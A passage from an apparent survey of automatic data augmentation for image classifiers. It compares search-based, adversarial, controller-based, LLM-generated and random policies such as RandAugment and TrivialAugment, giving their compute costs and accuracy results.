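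In the schedule for CIFAR-10, magnitudes rise quickly and level off around epoch 130. Ho and colleagues suspect that easy alterations help early and harder ones later, and they tested this on Wide-ResNet-28-10. The full schedule had an average error of 2.58% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They also ran three variants once each. Using only the schedule's last policy throughout gave 2.76%, putting its stages in random order gave 2.66%, and mixing all the stages together from the start gave 2.89%. The last two variants both remove the progression from easy to hard, but their errors differ by 0.23 percentage points, and the better one is only 0.08 points worse than the full schedule, so the evidence that the order matters is weak.

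The schedule also inverts colours often, while AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy does so for fewer than 1% of images. Both reach almost the same accuracy, so on CIFAR-10 two successful searches can produce policies that use an operation at very different rates, with little effect on accuracy.

### Searching with gradients

Reinforcement learning and evolution both work by trial and error, because there is no gradient to follow from one operation to another. Differentiable methods get round this by replacing the choice with a blend. In *Faster AutoAugment*, each place in a sub-policy holds all the operations at once during the search, and the output is a weighted sum of their results:

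Σₙ σ(w)ₙ · Oₙ(X),

where Oₙ(X) is image X after operation n and the softmax function σ turns the adjustable numbers w into weights that add up to 1. The program can now calculate how a small change in w would alter the result and adjust w accordingly. A low "temperature" setting pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that the blend stays close to a single operation. After the search, the program draws one actual operation for each place according to the weights.

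The search also has to approximate the gradient for magnitudes, because *posterize* works in whole bits and gives no usable gradient. It performs the operation exactly but calculates the gradient as if raising the magnitude by one unit raised every pixel by one unit. That assumption is false for posterizing, but the search still works well enough.

Faster AutoAugment also uses density matching, but it measures the match with a second network, the critic, which learns to tell augmented images from originals. The search adjusts the policy to reduce the distance the critic measures between them. A classification loss keeps the policy from making images of one class look like another. The search took 0.23 GPU-hours on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. With all 50,000 images and ten sub-policies, the error of a Wide-ResNet-40-2 rose from 3.7% to 4.1%. Training 80 sub-policies and drawing ten of them at random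 lowered it to 3.8%.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *DADA*, use gradients to minimize the loss on validation images, which is close to AutoAugment's original goal. Their program keeps a preference score α for every possible sub-policy s, adds random noise g to each score, and computes

c_s = exp((α_s + g_s)/τ) / Σ exp((α_s′ + g_s′)/τ),

where τ is again a temperature. The image goes through only the sub-policy with the highest noisy score, while the gradient flows through the smooth weights c. This trick, the Gumbel-Softmax, gives a biased gradient, so Li and colleagues add a small auxiliary network that removes the bias. The classifier and the policy learn together in one training run, instead of one complete run per policy.

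*Deep AutoAugment* (2022) picks the policy whose augmented images push a network's weights in nearly the same direction during training as the original images do. Like density matching, it favours alterations that make little difference to the network.

### Adversarial AutoAugment: raising the loss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, reversed the goal. Their controller, a recurrent network much like AutoAugment's, earns a reward when its policies make the classifier's training loss go up. The classifier meanwhile tries to bring the loss down:

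min over w, max over θ, of E[L(f_w(τ(x)), y)],

where w are the classifier's weights, θ the controller's, and τ(x) is image x after a policy τ from the controller. Zhang and colleagues reason that a network stops learning from images it already handles, so a fixed policy loses its value late in a long training run.

At the start of each epoch, the controller proposes eight policies. The program makes eight copies of every batch, alters each copy with a different policy, and trains the classifier on all of them together. At the end of the epoch, it compares the average losses of the eight policies and makes the ones with higher losses more probable. The method needs no separate search because it uses the losses from training the classifier. Zhang and colleagues kept the magnitudes within a moderate range so that training would converge. Within that range, stronger settings became more common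 as training went on, as did geometric operations such as *rotate* and *translate-x*.

Training with the eight copies takes eight times as much compute. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues estimate 1,280 GPU-hours, against 15,000 for AutoAugment's search plus 160 for the final training. The adversarial method therefore uses about a twelfth of the compute needed to run AutoAugment's search and then train, but eight times as much as training with AutoAugment's published policy.

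### Published costs and accuracies

The figures in the tables come from the original papers. The CIFAR-10 results use Wide-ResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.1% accuracy with standard augmentation and 96.9% with Cutout added. All five methods also use Cutout.

| Method | Search on CIFAR-10 (GPU-hours) | Processor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | P100 | 97.4 |
| Population Based Augmentation | 5 | Titan XP | 97.4 |
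| Fast AutoAugment | 3.5 | V100 | 97.3 |
| Faster AutoAugment | 0.23 | V100 | 97.4 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | no separate search; eight copies of each batch | V100 | 98.1 |

On ImageNet the network is ResNet-50, with a baseline of 76.3%. Ho and colleagues did not run their method on this dataset.

| Method | Search on ImageNet (GPU-hours) | Processor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 15,000 | P100 | 77.6 |
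| Fast AutoAugment | 450 | V100 | 77.6 |
| Faster AutoAugment | 2.3 | V100 | 76.5 |
| DADA | 1.3 | Titan XP | 77.5 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | no separate search; 1,280 for training | V100 | 79.4 |

The V100 is a newer and faster processor than the P100, so the ratios between the hours somewhat overstate the reduction in computation, but the faster hardware is far from enough to explain a thousandfold reduction. The accuracies are not fully comparable either, because the baselines and training schedules differ. Faster AutoAugment could not reproduce the usual ImageNet baseline and started from 75.9%. Its gain over that baseline is 0.6 points, although its text gives 1.0. It trained for 200 epochs, and Cubuk and colleagues trained for 270. Zhang and colleagues trained for 120, but used eight versions of every image in each epoch.

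Among the methods that train on one version of each image, CIFAR-10 accuracies differ by 0.1 points, while the compute used for the search differs by a factor of about 20,000. If AutoAugment's long search had found a rare and valuable policy, the much shorter searches should have missed it at least some of the time. There are some signs that shorter searches lose accuracy on larger networks. With PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, AutoAugment had an error of 10.7% and Fast AutoAugment 11.7%. On ImageNet with ResNet-200, however, Fast AutoAugment was more accurate, at 80.6% against 80.0%.

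Adversarial AutoAugment stands out in both tables, and Zhang and colleagues measured what contributed to its gain on ImageNet. Using eight copies of each batch with standard augmentation, together with a different learning-rate schedule, raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.3%. Giving the copies random policies raised it to 78.3%, already above AutoAugment's 77.6%. Adding the adversarial reward raised it to 79.4%, so the search for hard images accounts for only about a third of the total gain.

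### Easy images and hard images

Fast AutoAugment searches for alterations that leave an image easy to classify, while Adversarial AutoAugment searches for ones that make it hard. Both improve on the baseline, and by similar amounts if the effect of the eight copies is excluded. Fast AutoAugment adds 1.3 points to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, and the adversarial reward adds 1.1 points over random policies.

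The most likely explanation is that neither program gets close to the extreme of its own objective. The easiest images are hardly altered, and training on them would be little better than training without a policy. The hardest are probably those where the object is no longer recognizable. Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) tested the hard extreme in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*. After every epoch, they measured the loss under each available policy on the entire training set and trained on the policy with the highest loss. This solves the adversarial problem exactly, whereas Zhang and colleagues' controller approximates it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell about one point below the Cutout baseline. Random policies beat the baseline by 0.5 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100.

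The exact solution used the strongest magnitudes 77% of the time and chose *rotate*, *invert* or *brightness* for more than half of its operations. Zhang and colleagues' controller used the strongest magnitudes less than 30% of the time and spread its choices almost evenly over the operations. Blaas and colleagues conclude that the controller was never very adversarial. It learned slowly from noisy rewards while the classifier kept changing, so it behaved much like a random policy that gradually got stronger.

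This explains why the adversarial method does no harm, but it explains less well why the method beats random policies. In Zhang and colleagues' own ImageNet comparison, random policies with eight copies of each batch scored 1.1 points lower than the adversarial method. If that advantage came from a gradual increase in augmentation strength, scheduling the increase deliberately should work too. Blaas and colleagues tried several such schedules, and the best was slightly ahead of random policies on CIFAR-10 but behind them on CIFAR-100. They used at most two copies of each batch and did not rerun the original controller, so the adversarial method's advantage may depend on conditions they didn't recreate.

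None of the search papers measured accuracy under distribution shift, but their search objectives give some indication of what to expect. Density matching keeps augmentations whose output resembles the training images, so it should help on shifted images about as much as its gain in clean accuracy predicts. That would mean positive relative robustness and effective robustness near zero. The same should hold for Population Based Augmentation and DADA, because their validation images come from the same source as the training images.

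An adversarial policy concentrates on alterations that the network handles badly. This could produce positive effective robustness if the shift resembles one of the operations, as when new photographs are darker or the camera is tilted. But a high loss doesn't mean that an alteration is likely to occur in practice. Inverted colours are hard for a network, for example, but cameras almost never produce them. A real shift may also lie outside all 16 operations, such as a change in image texture from a new scanner. Zhang and colleagues write that hard examples make the network learn "more robust features", but they support this with accuracy on clean images.

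*Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy network to choose alterations for each photograph separately. The network is rewarded for making seedlings harder to detect and penalized for distorting the structure of the picture, a penalty meant to keep the hard images realistic. On photographs of garlic fields in strong sun and deep shadow, the detection score was 91.6%, 0.9 points above the baseline and 0.2 above the best earlier method. All 561 photographs come from one camera platform, so the result is weak evidence of a gain on images from other platforms.

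### Ctrl-A: a target for difficulty

Later methods often adjust the policy while the final network trains. Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, treat augmentation strength as an engineer treats the temperature of a room, with a target value and a controller that corrects deviations from it. The quantity they control is

κ = loss on augmented training images / loss on plain validation images.

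A κ below 1 means the network does better on its training images than on new ones, a sign that it is memorizing the training images. Christensen and colleagues set the target at 2, so the training images should be clearly harder than ordinary ones, but only by a fixed amount. Their method aims for a difficulty between the easy images of Fast AutoAugment and the hard ones of Adversarial AutoAugment.

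Every five epochs the program applies each operation to 1,000 validation images at strengths from zero to the maximum. It divides the accuracy at each strength by the accuracy on the plain images. An operation's upper limit for the next five epochs is the strength at which this ratio falls to a threshold ξ, which is the same for all operations. The controller then moves the threshold according to

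new ξ = ξ + (1 − ξ)(κ − 2).

Suppose ξ is 0.8 and κ has been 1.5. The training images are too easy, so the formula lowers ξ by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.7. If the network correctly classifies 90% of the plain validation images and 63% of those rotated by 40 degrees, the ratio at 40 degrees is 0.7. The program then rotates training images by random angles of up to 40 degrees. An operation that reduces accuracy at a lower strength, perhaps a sideways shift, gets a lower limit. The program applies two randomly chosen operations to each training image.

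Christensen and colleagues compared Ctrl-A with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength and adjusts nothing. Training with Ctrl-A takes about 10% longer. Both methods used the same augmentation space. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | TrivialAugment | Ctrl-A |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual training | 97.60 ± 0.07 | 97.53 ± 0.08 |
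| CIFAR-10, 500 epochs without Cutout | 97.89 ± 0.18 | 98.20 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.03 ± 0.22 | 84.39 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN, without the extra images | 98.13 ± 0.05 | 98.33 ± 0.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.74 ± 0.24 | 70.55 ± 0.29 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.36 ± 0.25 | 72.14 ± 0.75 |

Ctrl-A is ahead in five of the six tests, though some of the intervals overlap. The first two rows suggest why the usual CIFAR-10 test shows so little difference between the methods. Cutout already makes the training images hard, and with it TrivialAugment happens to settle at a κ of about 2 without a controller. When Christensen and colleagues removed Cutout, TrivialAugment's κ fell to about 0.75 and its accuracy dropped, while Ctrl-A strengthened its other operations and lost almost no accuracy.

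The augmentation space mattered about as much as the controller. In the 500-epoch test, switching TrivialAugment from RandAugment's space to the one designed for Ctrl-A raised accuracy from 97.51% to 97.89%, and adding the controller raised it to 98.20%. Christensen and colleagues ran their experiments on a single desktop graphics card and did not test on the full ImageNet. These benchmarks all measure clean accuracy, so it is still unknown whether controlling the level of difficulty helps under distribution shift.

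### Transformations written by a language model

All the methods described so far choose from a list of operations that people drew up. In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues instead had language models write the transformations as code. They used two coding models, OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each model first wrote ten programs per dataset before any fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to improve a given program, using pairs in which the second program had scored better than the first. Over 27 rounds of writing, scoring and further training, each fine-tuned model produced 270 programs per dataset.

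For comparison, the researchers drew 6,000 random combinations of one to three standard operations for each dataset. They took the candidates from each source that scored best after one epoch of training and retrained a ResNet-18 with each for 20 epochs. The table shows the highest resulting accuracy from each source, in percent.

| Source of the policy | Candidates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
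|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 80.4 | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Random combinations | 6,000 | 81.2 | 50.3 | 93.9 |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 87.3 | 54.4 | 94.2 |
| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 86.3 | 48.7 | 95.4 |
| Qwen | 10 | 81.4 | 58.3 | 93.6 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 270 | 88.8 | 49.1 | 95.9 |

A language model wrote the best program for every dataset, beating the random combinations by 7.6, 8.0 and 1.9 points. Scoring ten programs took 7 to 18 GPU-minutes, while scoring the 6,000 combinations took 72 to 178 GPU-hours. The fine-tuned models' 270 programs took 3 to 8 GPU-hours, but the models' training material came from the 6,000 combinations, so their total compute includes that search.

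Fine-tuning helped both models on SVHN but neither on CIFAR-100. This may be because it trained them to raise one-epoch scores, which predicted later accuracy better on SVHN than on CIFAR-100.

Luck may account for part of the leads, because it affects the best of 6,000 one-epoch scores more than the best of ten. Shrestha and colleagues could have checked this by retraining a small random sample of the combinations, but they did not. TrivialAugment had one run at default settings, while each language model's figure is the best of ten. All the runs used a single random seed. The accuracies are also far below the 97% or more that the methods above reach on CIFAR-10 with larger networks and 200 epochs, and a program that speeds up learning over 20 epochs may have no advantage after 200. Shrestha and colleagues also tested the programs on a second network, MobileNetV2, where the ranking on CIFAR-10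 stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.86), but they did not test them on images from a different source.

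## RandAugment: random operations with two settings

On CIFAR-10, searches that used less compute found policies about as good as AutoAugment's, and random policies came close. In 2019 Cubuk and colleagues introduced RandAugment, which drops the separate search and picks operations at random. It has only two settings: N, the number of operations applied to each image, and M, the magnitude they all share. A programmer can tune both as part of training, like the learning rate, on the actual network and dataset.

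### The algorithm

For every training image, RandAugment draws N operations from the list of K = 14, each with probability 1/14, and applies them in the order drawn at magnitude M. The same operation can be drawn more than once. The published code for this is two lines of Python.

With N = 2 there are 14 × 14 = 196 ordered pairs of operations, and each comes up about 0.5% of the time. Suppose M is 9 and the image is a photograph of a ship. The first draw gives *rotate*, which turns the picture left or right by nine tenths of 30 degrees, or 27 degrees. The second gives *color*, which multiplies the strength of the colours by 1.72. On the next pass the same photograph might go through *translate-y* and then *equalize*. About one image in seven draws *identity* at least once and so is changed by at most one operation.

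AutoAugment searched a space of about 10³² policies. For RandAugment with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues tried N = 1, 2 and 3 with six magnitudes from 5 to 15, at most 18 combinations. N = 2 with M = 9 did best. On CIFAR-10 they fixed N at 3 and tried five magnitudes. Each setting requires a full training run, so an exhaustive grid would take a lot of compute.

The equal probabilities are based on earlier evidence that searched policies help mainly by making the training images more varied, which random choice also does. The shared magnitude is based on the schedules from Population Based Augmentation, where the magnitudes of different operations rose in much the same way. Cubuk and colleagues tested the second assumption on CIFAR-10 by varying the magnitude of one operation while the others stayed fixed. The best separate value for *rotate* improved accuracy by less than 0.2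 points, and for *translate-x* by less than 0.1. Keeping M constant, choosing it at random and raising it during training all gave 97.2% or 97.3% accuracy with Wide-ResNet-28-10, and they chose a constant M because it needs only a single number.

M is an imperfect measure of strength. If the scale works as in AutoAugment's released code, raising M from 1 to 5 strengthens rotations and shears but weakens *color*, *contrast*, *brightness* and *sharpness*, which have no effect at magnitude 5.

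RandAugment's code also differs from its description. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, found that the repository linked from the RandAugment paper has 16 operations. It lacks *identity* and adds *invert*, Cutout and a variant of *solarize*. Its *contrast* operation is also faulty, because it uses the number of pixels divided by 256 instead of the image's average brightness. For a 224-by-224 image that value is always 196, a light grey, so the operation tends to brighten or darken the image and changes the contrast little. If the published ImageNet results came from this code, they were obtained with the faulty *contrast* operation.

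### The argument against proxy tasks

Dropping the search saves computation. Cubuk and colleagues also argue that a search on a small task finds the wrong policy for a large one. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with N = 1.

In their first experiment, Cubuk and colleagues varied the width of the network. The last number in a name like Wide-ResNet-28-10 multiplies the number of filters in each layer, so that network is five times as wide as Wide-ResNet-28-2. They trained networks of seven widths on 45,000 images at magnitudes from 0 to 30, with 20 runs for each setting. The best magnitude rose steadily with width. They take this to mean that larger networks need stronger distortion to keep them from overfitting, or fitting the training images too closely to do well on new ones. AutoAugment's policy has the same average magnitude for every network.

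The second experiment kept the network at Wide-ResNet-28-10 and varied the number of training images over eight sizes. Augmentation helped more when images were scarce, adding 3.0 points with a smaller training set and 1.5 with a larger one. But the best magnitude was higher for the larger training sets. AutoAugment's proxy task for CIFAR-10 used a narrow network and 4,000 images, so the two experiments suggest that its policy would be too weak for a wide network trained on all 50,000.

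Smaller training sets did best with weaker augmentation, which is surprising because augmentation reduces memorization and networks memorize small sets more easily. Cubuk and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that aggressive augmentation gives a small dataset a low signal-to-noise ratio. Strong alterations sometimes hide what a picture shows, and a set of 1,000 images has few clear examples of each class to make up for the damaged ones.

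The length of training may also be part of the explanation. Over the same number of epochs, a network trained on 10,000 images goes through ten times as many weight updates as one trained on 1,000. Chou tested the effect of training length separately, keeping the training set fixed. Chou trained a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, on ImageNet for between 30 and 300 epochs. The experiments also varied the smallest random crop allowed, where a smaller crop means stronger augmentation. At 30 epochs, a minimum of 25% of the image area worked best of the six values tried, with 69.7% accuracy against 67.1% for a minimum of 2.5%. At 300 epochs the order was reversed, with 78.9% for the 25% minimum and 79.8% for the 2.5% minimum. Longer training was therefore enough to raise the best augmentation strength. However, Chou varied only the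 crops and not RandAugment's magnitude.

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) varied RandAugment together with mixup and other forms of regularization (techniques against overfitting). When they trained vision transformers of several sizes on ImageNet for 300 epochs, nearly every setting helped. They also trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images, for only 30 epochs to keep the total amount of training roughly constant. There, nearly every setting hurt all but the largest networks. When they trained on ImageNet-21k for 300 epochs, augmentation helped more of the networks, although the smaller ones still lost accuracy. In these experiments, more data alone made augmentation less useful, and longer training made it more useful again.

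Some results in the RandAugment paper go against its trend of larger training sets favoring stronger augmentation. On SVHN's ordinary training images, the best magnitude was 9 for both the narrow and the wide network. Adding the extra images made the training set eight times as large, but the best magnitudes fell to 5 for the narrow network and 7 for the wide one. This does not refute the trend, because the extra images are easier and Cubuk and colleagues tried only four magnitudes, but it makes "more data, stronger augmentation" unsafe as a rule. The case against proxy tasks still holds in a more general form, because the best strength depends on the network, the data and the length of training, and a proxy task changes all three.

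### Clean accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in percent. According to the RandAugment paper, the standard augmentation on CIFAR and SVHN includes Cutout, but some of the paper's baseline figures match earlier results without it. The RandAugment figures for CIFAR and SVHN are averages of ten runs.

| Test | Standard | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
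| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| SVHN without extra images, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
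| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

If policies from a proxy task are too weak for large networks, RandAugment's advantage over AutoAugment should grow with network size. It does on ImageNet, where the two methods tie on ResNet-50 and RandAugment leads by 0.6 points on both EfficientNets, a newer and more accurate family of networks. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment trails by 0.2 points on the narrow network and leads by 0.4 on the wide one. On CIFAR-10, it trails by 0.1 points on both, so any weakness in AutoAugment's policy did no visible harm there.

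RandAugment's lead over AutoAugment on the EfficientNets has more than one possible cause. The best magnitude for B5 was 17, and for B7 Cubuk and colleagues tried only 17, 25, 28 and 31. All of these are above the maximum on AutoAugment's scale, so its search could not have chosen them on a task of any size. The EfficientNets also trained for 350 epochs, compared with 180 for ResNet-50, and longer training may itself require stronger augmentation.

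Luck in choosing the settings is a smaller concern. The final ImageNet scores may come from the same images used to choose the best N and M. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With that much noise, picking the best of 18 equally good settings would add roughly 0.2 points, and picking the best of four would add about 0.1. That could affect the tie on ResNet-50 but is too little to explain a lead of 0.6 points.

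On the house numbers in SVHN, RandAugment scored slightly higher than AutoAugment, although Cubuk and colleagues used the same 14 operations as for animals and vehicles. SVHN had seemed to be the dataset with the most to gain from its own policy. AutoAugment's policy for it often inverts colours, an operation that RandAugment's list leaves out, though *solarize*, which inverts only the brighter pixels, may partly replace it. With the narrow network, RandAugment reached 98.3% accuracy on the ordinary training images, compared with 98.2% for standard augmentation with the half a million extra images.

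Cubuk and colleagues also tested RandAugment on object detection, where a network has to find, label and draw a box around every object in a photograph. They used the COCO dataset, which scores detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 100 that covers both labels and boxes. With a ResNet-101 inside the detector, the standard augmentation scored 38.8, RandAugment 40.1 and AutoAugment 40.4. With a ResNet-200, the scores were 39.9, 41.9 and 42.1. AutoAugment's search had taken about 15,000 GPU-hours, while RandAugment needed six training runs to choose M. AutoAugment also had extra operations that altered the contents of an object's box. RandAugment didn't have these in the comparison, so AutoAugment's small lead may come from them and not from the search.

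### What each operation contributes

To find out which operations matter, Cubuk and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of the 14 operations, at N = 3 and M = 4. They left out mirroring, random crops and Cutout to isolate RandAugment's effect. The table shows the average change in validation accuracy from adding each operation to a subset.

| Operation | Change (points) |
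|---|---|
| *rotate* | +1.3 |
| *shear-x*, *shear-y* | +0.9 each |
| *translate-x*, *translate-y* | +0.4 each |
| *autoContrast*, *sharpness*, *identity* | +0.1 each |
| *contrast*, *color*, *brightness*, *equalize* | 0.0 each |
| *solarize* | −0.1 |
| *posterize* | −0.3 |

Random subsets of two operations raised accuracy by more than one point on average, and the median kept rising as the subsets grew. Subsets that contained *rotate* had higher and less variable accuracy. *Posterize* lowered accuracy in subsets of every size, so removing it from the full list could improve accuracy slightly, at least for this network.

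These numbers seem to conflict with AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy, which mostly changes colour and tone and rarely rotates or shears. The random crops normally used with that policy already shift the images, but they don't rotate or shear them, so they don't explain why the policy rarely does. The shared magnitude explains more of the difference. If RandAugment converts magnitudes as AutoAugment's code does, M = 4 gives *color*, *contrast*, *brightness* and *sharpness* a factor of 0.82, close to the 1 that leaves an image unchanged. The ablation therefore shows only that mild colour changes do very little, and the value of the strong ones AutoAugment could pick remains open.

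In the same paper, Cubuk and colleagues test how much accuracy is lost by giving every operation the same probability. With N = 2 there are 28 probabilities, one for each operation in each of the two positions. They started from equal values and used gradients to adjust them to improve the network's accuracy on altered images it had not trained on. Fast AutoAugment uses the same criterion, called density matching. The accuracies are in percent.

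| Training images and network | RandAugment | Learned probabilities | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| 4,000, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| All of CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| All of CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

Learning the probability of choosing each operation raised accuracy in every test, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. It takes a lot of computation because the program has to apply all 14 operations to every image at each position, and Cubuk and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet.

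AutoAugment's widest lead over RandAugment, 0.9 points, comes with the wide network and 4,000 training images. AutoAugment's search also used 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the training set here is the same size as the one in the proxy task. With the full training set, the lead shrinks to 0.1 points. A searched policy seems to have an advantage when the proxy task closely resembles the final task, and to lose most of it when the final task is larger.

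For full-sized training sets, searching over the fine settings therefore gains little. Separate magnitudes added less than 0.2 points in the cases tested, and learned probabilities added 0.1 to 0.3. Choosing the overall strength can matter more, judging by the EfficientNets, and takes only a handful of training runs. The list of operations also matters, since *rotate* alone added 1.3 points when no other augmentation was present. Cubuk and colleagues leave open how to fit the list to a task and whether some datasets still need a separate search.

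### RandAugment in later training recipes

RandAugment found its widest use in vision transformers. A convolutional network such as ResNet processes neighbouring pixels together by design, but a transformer has to learn from examples how the parts of an image relate, so it needs more images or more augmentation. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT, a recipe for training transformers on ImageNet alone. The standard-sized DeiT reached 81.8% accuracy with RandAugment, 81.2% with AutoAugment and 79.6% with neither. All three runs also used mixup and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels. The other training settings were those chosen for the RandAugment version, which may have favoured it slightly. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026)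 describes automatic augmentation as widely adopted for transformers trained without a very large dataset.

Convolutional networks benefited from the same techniques. Wightman and colleagues wrote 100-, 300- and 600-epoch training recipes for ResNet-50, with RandAugment at magnitudes of 6, 7 and 7. The longest recipe reached 80.4%, compared with 77.6% in the RandAugment paper, but it also changed the loss function, the optimizer and much else. The exact magnitude made little difference. Accuracy was 79.6% when they lowered it from 7 to 6 in the 300-epoch recipe and doubled the strength of mixup, against an average of 79.7% for the published recipe. A ResNet-152, three times as deep, rose from 81.8% to 82.4% with more RandAugment, more mixup and more stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training). This fits the finding that larger networks need stronger augmentation, although all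 three changed at once.

*EfficientNetV2* (2021) describes a recipe that starts training on small images with weak augmentation, then increases both image size and magnitude in stages. Cubuk and colleagues had found no benefit from increasing the magnitude during training, but they kept image size fixed, so the two results do not conflict.

By 2022 the case for RandAugment on transformers was weaker. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) points out that researchers had developed RandAugment's list of operations on convolutional networks, and that transformers might need something else. Its replacement, 3-Augment, turns an image grey, solarizes it or blurs it, with equal probability, and then adds the usual mirroring and a small random colour change. It has no magnitude to tune for each new network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent; ViT-B and ViT-L are a medium-sized and a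 large vision transformer.

| Augmentation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 79.7 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| RandAugment | 79.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 79.5 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| 3-Augment | 79.4 | 83.1 | 84.2 |

On ResNet-50, the four methods are within 0.3 points of each other. On the transformers, 3-Augment is ahead of RandAugment by 0.4 and 0.2 points, and it also leads on ImageNetV2. Repeated runs of ViT-B vary by about 0.1 points, so 3-Augment's small lead on that model is probably real. On the smaller ViT-S, however, RandAugment scored 80.7% and 3-Augment 80.4%. When Touvron and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet, 3-Augment was ahead on all three sizes, by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

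They also built 3-Augment up one operation at a time on ViT-B. Mirroring, crops and the small colour change gave 81.4%. Adding the grey operation lowered this to 81.0%, adding blur raised it to 82.7%, and adding *solarize* raised it to 83.1%. Some of blur's gain may come from leaving more images in colour. If the program always picks one operation from the list, every training image turns grey when grey is the only option, but only half do once blur is added. Even so, grey and blur together beat the starting point by 1.3 points, and Gaussian blur is not among RandAugment's 14 operations, so a search limited to that list could not have selected it.

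Both methods remain in use. *Vision-LSTM* (2024) uses the full DeiT III recipe, including 3-Augment, to retrain a small transformer for comparison. Chou's 2026 transformers still train with RandAugment, in the 16-operation version that fixes the contrast fault.

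## TrivialAugment: one random operation and nothing to tune

RandAugment still needs values for N and M, and finding them takes several full training runs. In 2021 Müller and Hutter published TrivialAugment, which has neither setting. They built it as a baseline because they doubted that the policies found by earlier methods were fitted to a particular network and dataset.

### The procedure

For every training image, TrivialAugment picks one operation from the list and a magnitude from 0 to 30, both uniformly at random, and applies the operation once. For example, it might pick *rotate* at magnitude 20, which turns the picture by 20 degrees in RandAugment's augmentation space. On the next pass, the same image might get *color* at magnitude 3, which multiplies the strength of the colours by 0.28 and leaves the picture almost grey. One image in 14 gets *identity* and stays unchanged.

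TrivialAugment differs from RandAugment with N = 1 because it draws a random magnitude for each image, while RandAugment uses one magnitude for the whole training run. No choice of N and M therefore reproduces it. At M = 9 on its 0-to-10 scale, RandAugment turns every image that draws *rotate* by 27 degrees, whereas TrivialAugment can use any angle from 0 to 30 degrees. Cubuk and colleagues had earlier tried drawing M at random but settled on a constant. A random magnitude needs a lower and an upper limit, and TrivialAugment avoids tuning these by using the whole scale.

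### UniformAugment and the case for not searching

*UniformAugment* (LingChen, Khonsari and colleagues, 2020) had proposed another method without a search a year earlier. It draws two operations for each image. For each operation, it also draws a magnitude from a continuous range and a probability between 0 and 1, then applies the operation with that probability. Each operation is applied half the time on average, so a quarter of the images get neither operation, half get one and a quarter get both. The average is one operation per image, as in TrivialAugment. Unlike TrivialAugment's list, UniformAugment's list of 15 operations includes *invert* and Cutout and leaves out *identity*.

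LingChen and colleagues also argue that choosing augmentations at random should be enough, with no search for the best ones, if the augmentation space is approximately invariant. By this they mean that most of the altered images still fit their labels and could plausibly belong to the dataset. Training on many such versions of an image averages out some of the noise in the gradient.

To test this, they changed the ranges of the operations on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. The error was 2.67% with the usual ranges, 2.77% with narrower ones and 2.99% with wider ones. Two operations per image worked best, and accuracy fell quickly beyond four. These results fit their explanation that narrow ranges add too little variety and wide ones produce images that no longer belong to the dataset.

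The argument explains why averaging over alterations helps, but not why they should all have equal weight, since a searched policy also averages over many alterations. The argument also depends on someone having already found a suitable space of alterations. LingChen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future research should search for good spaces instead of good policies within them.

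### Five methods in one training setup

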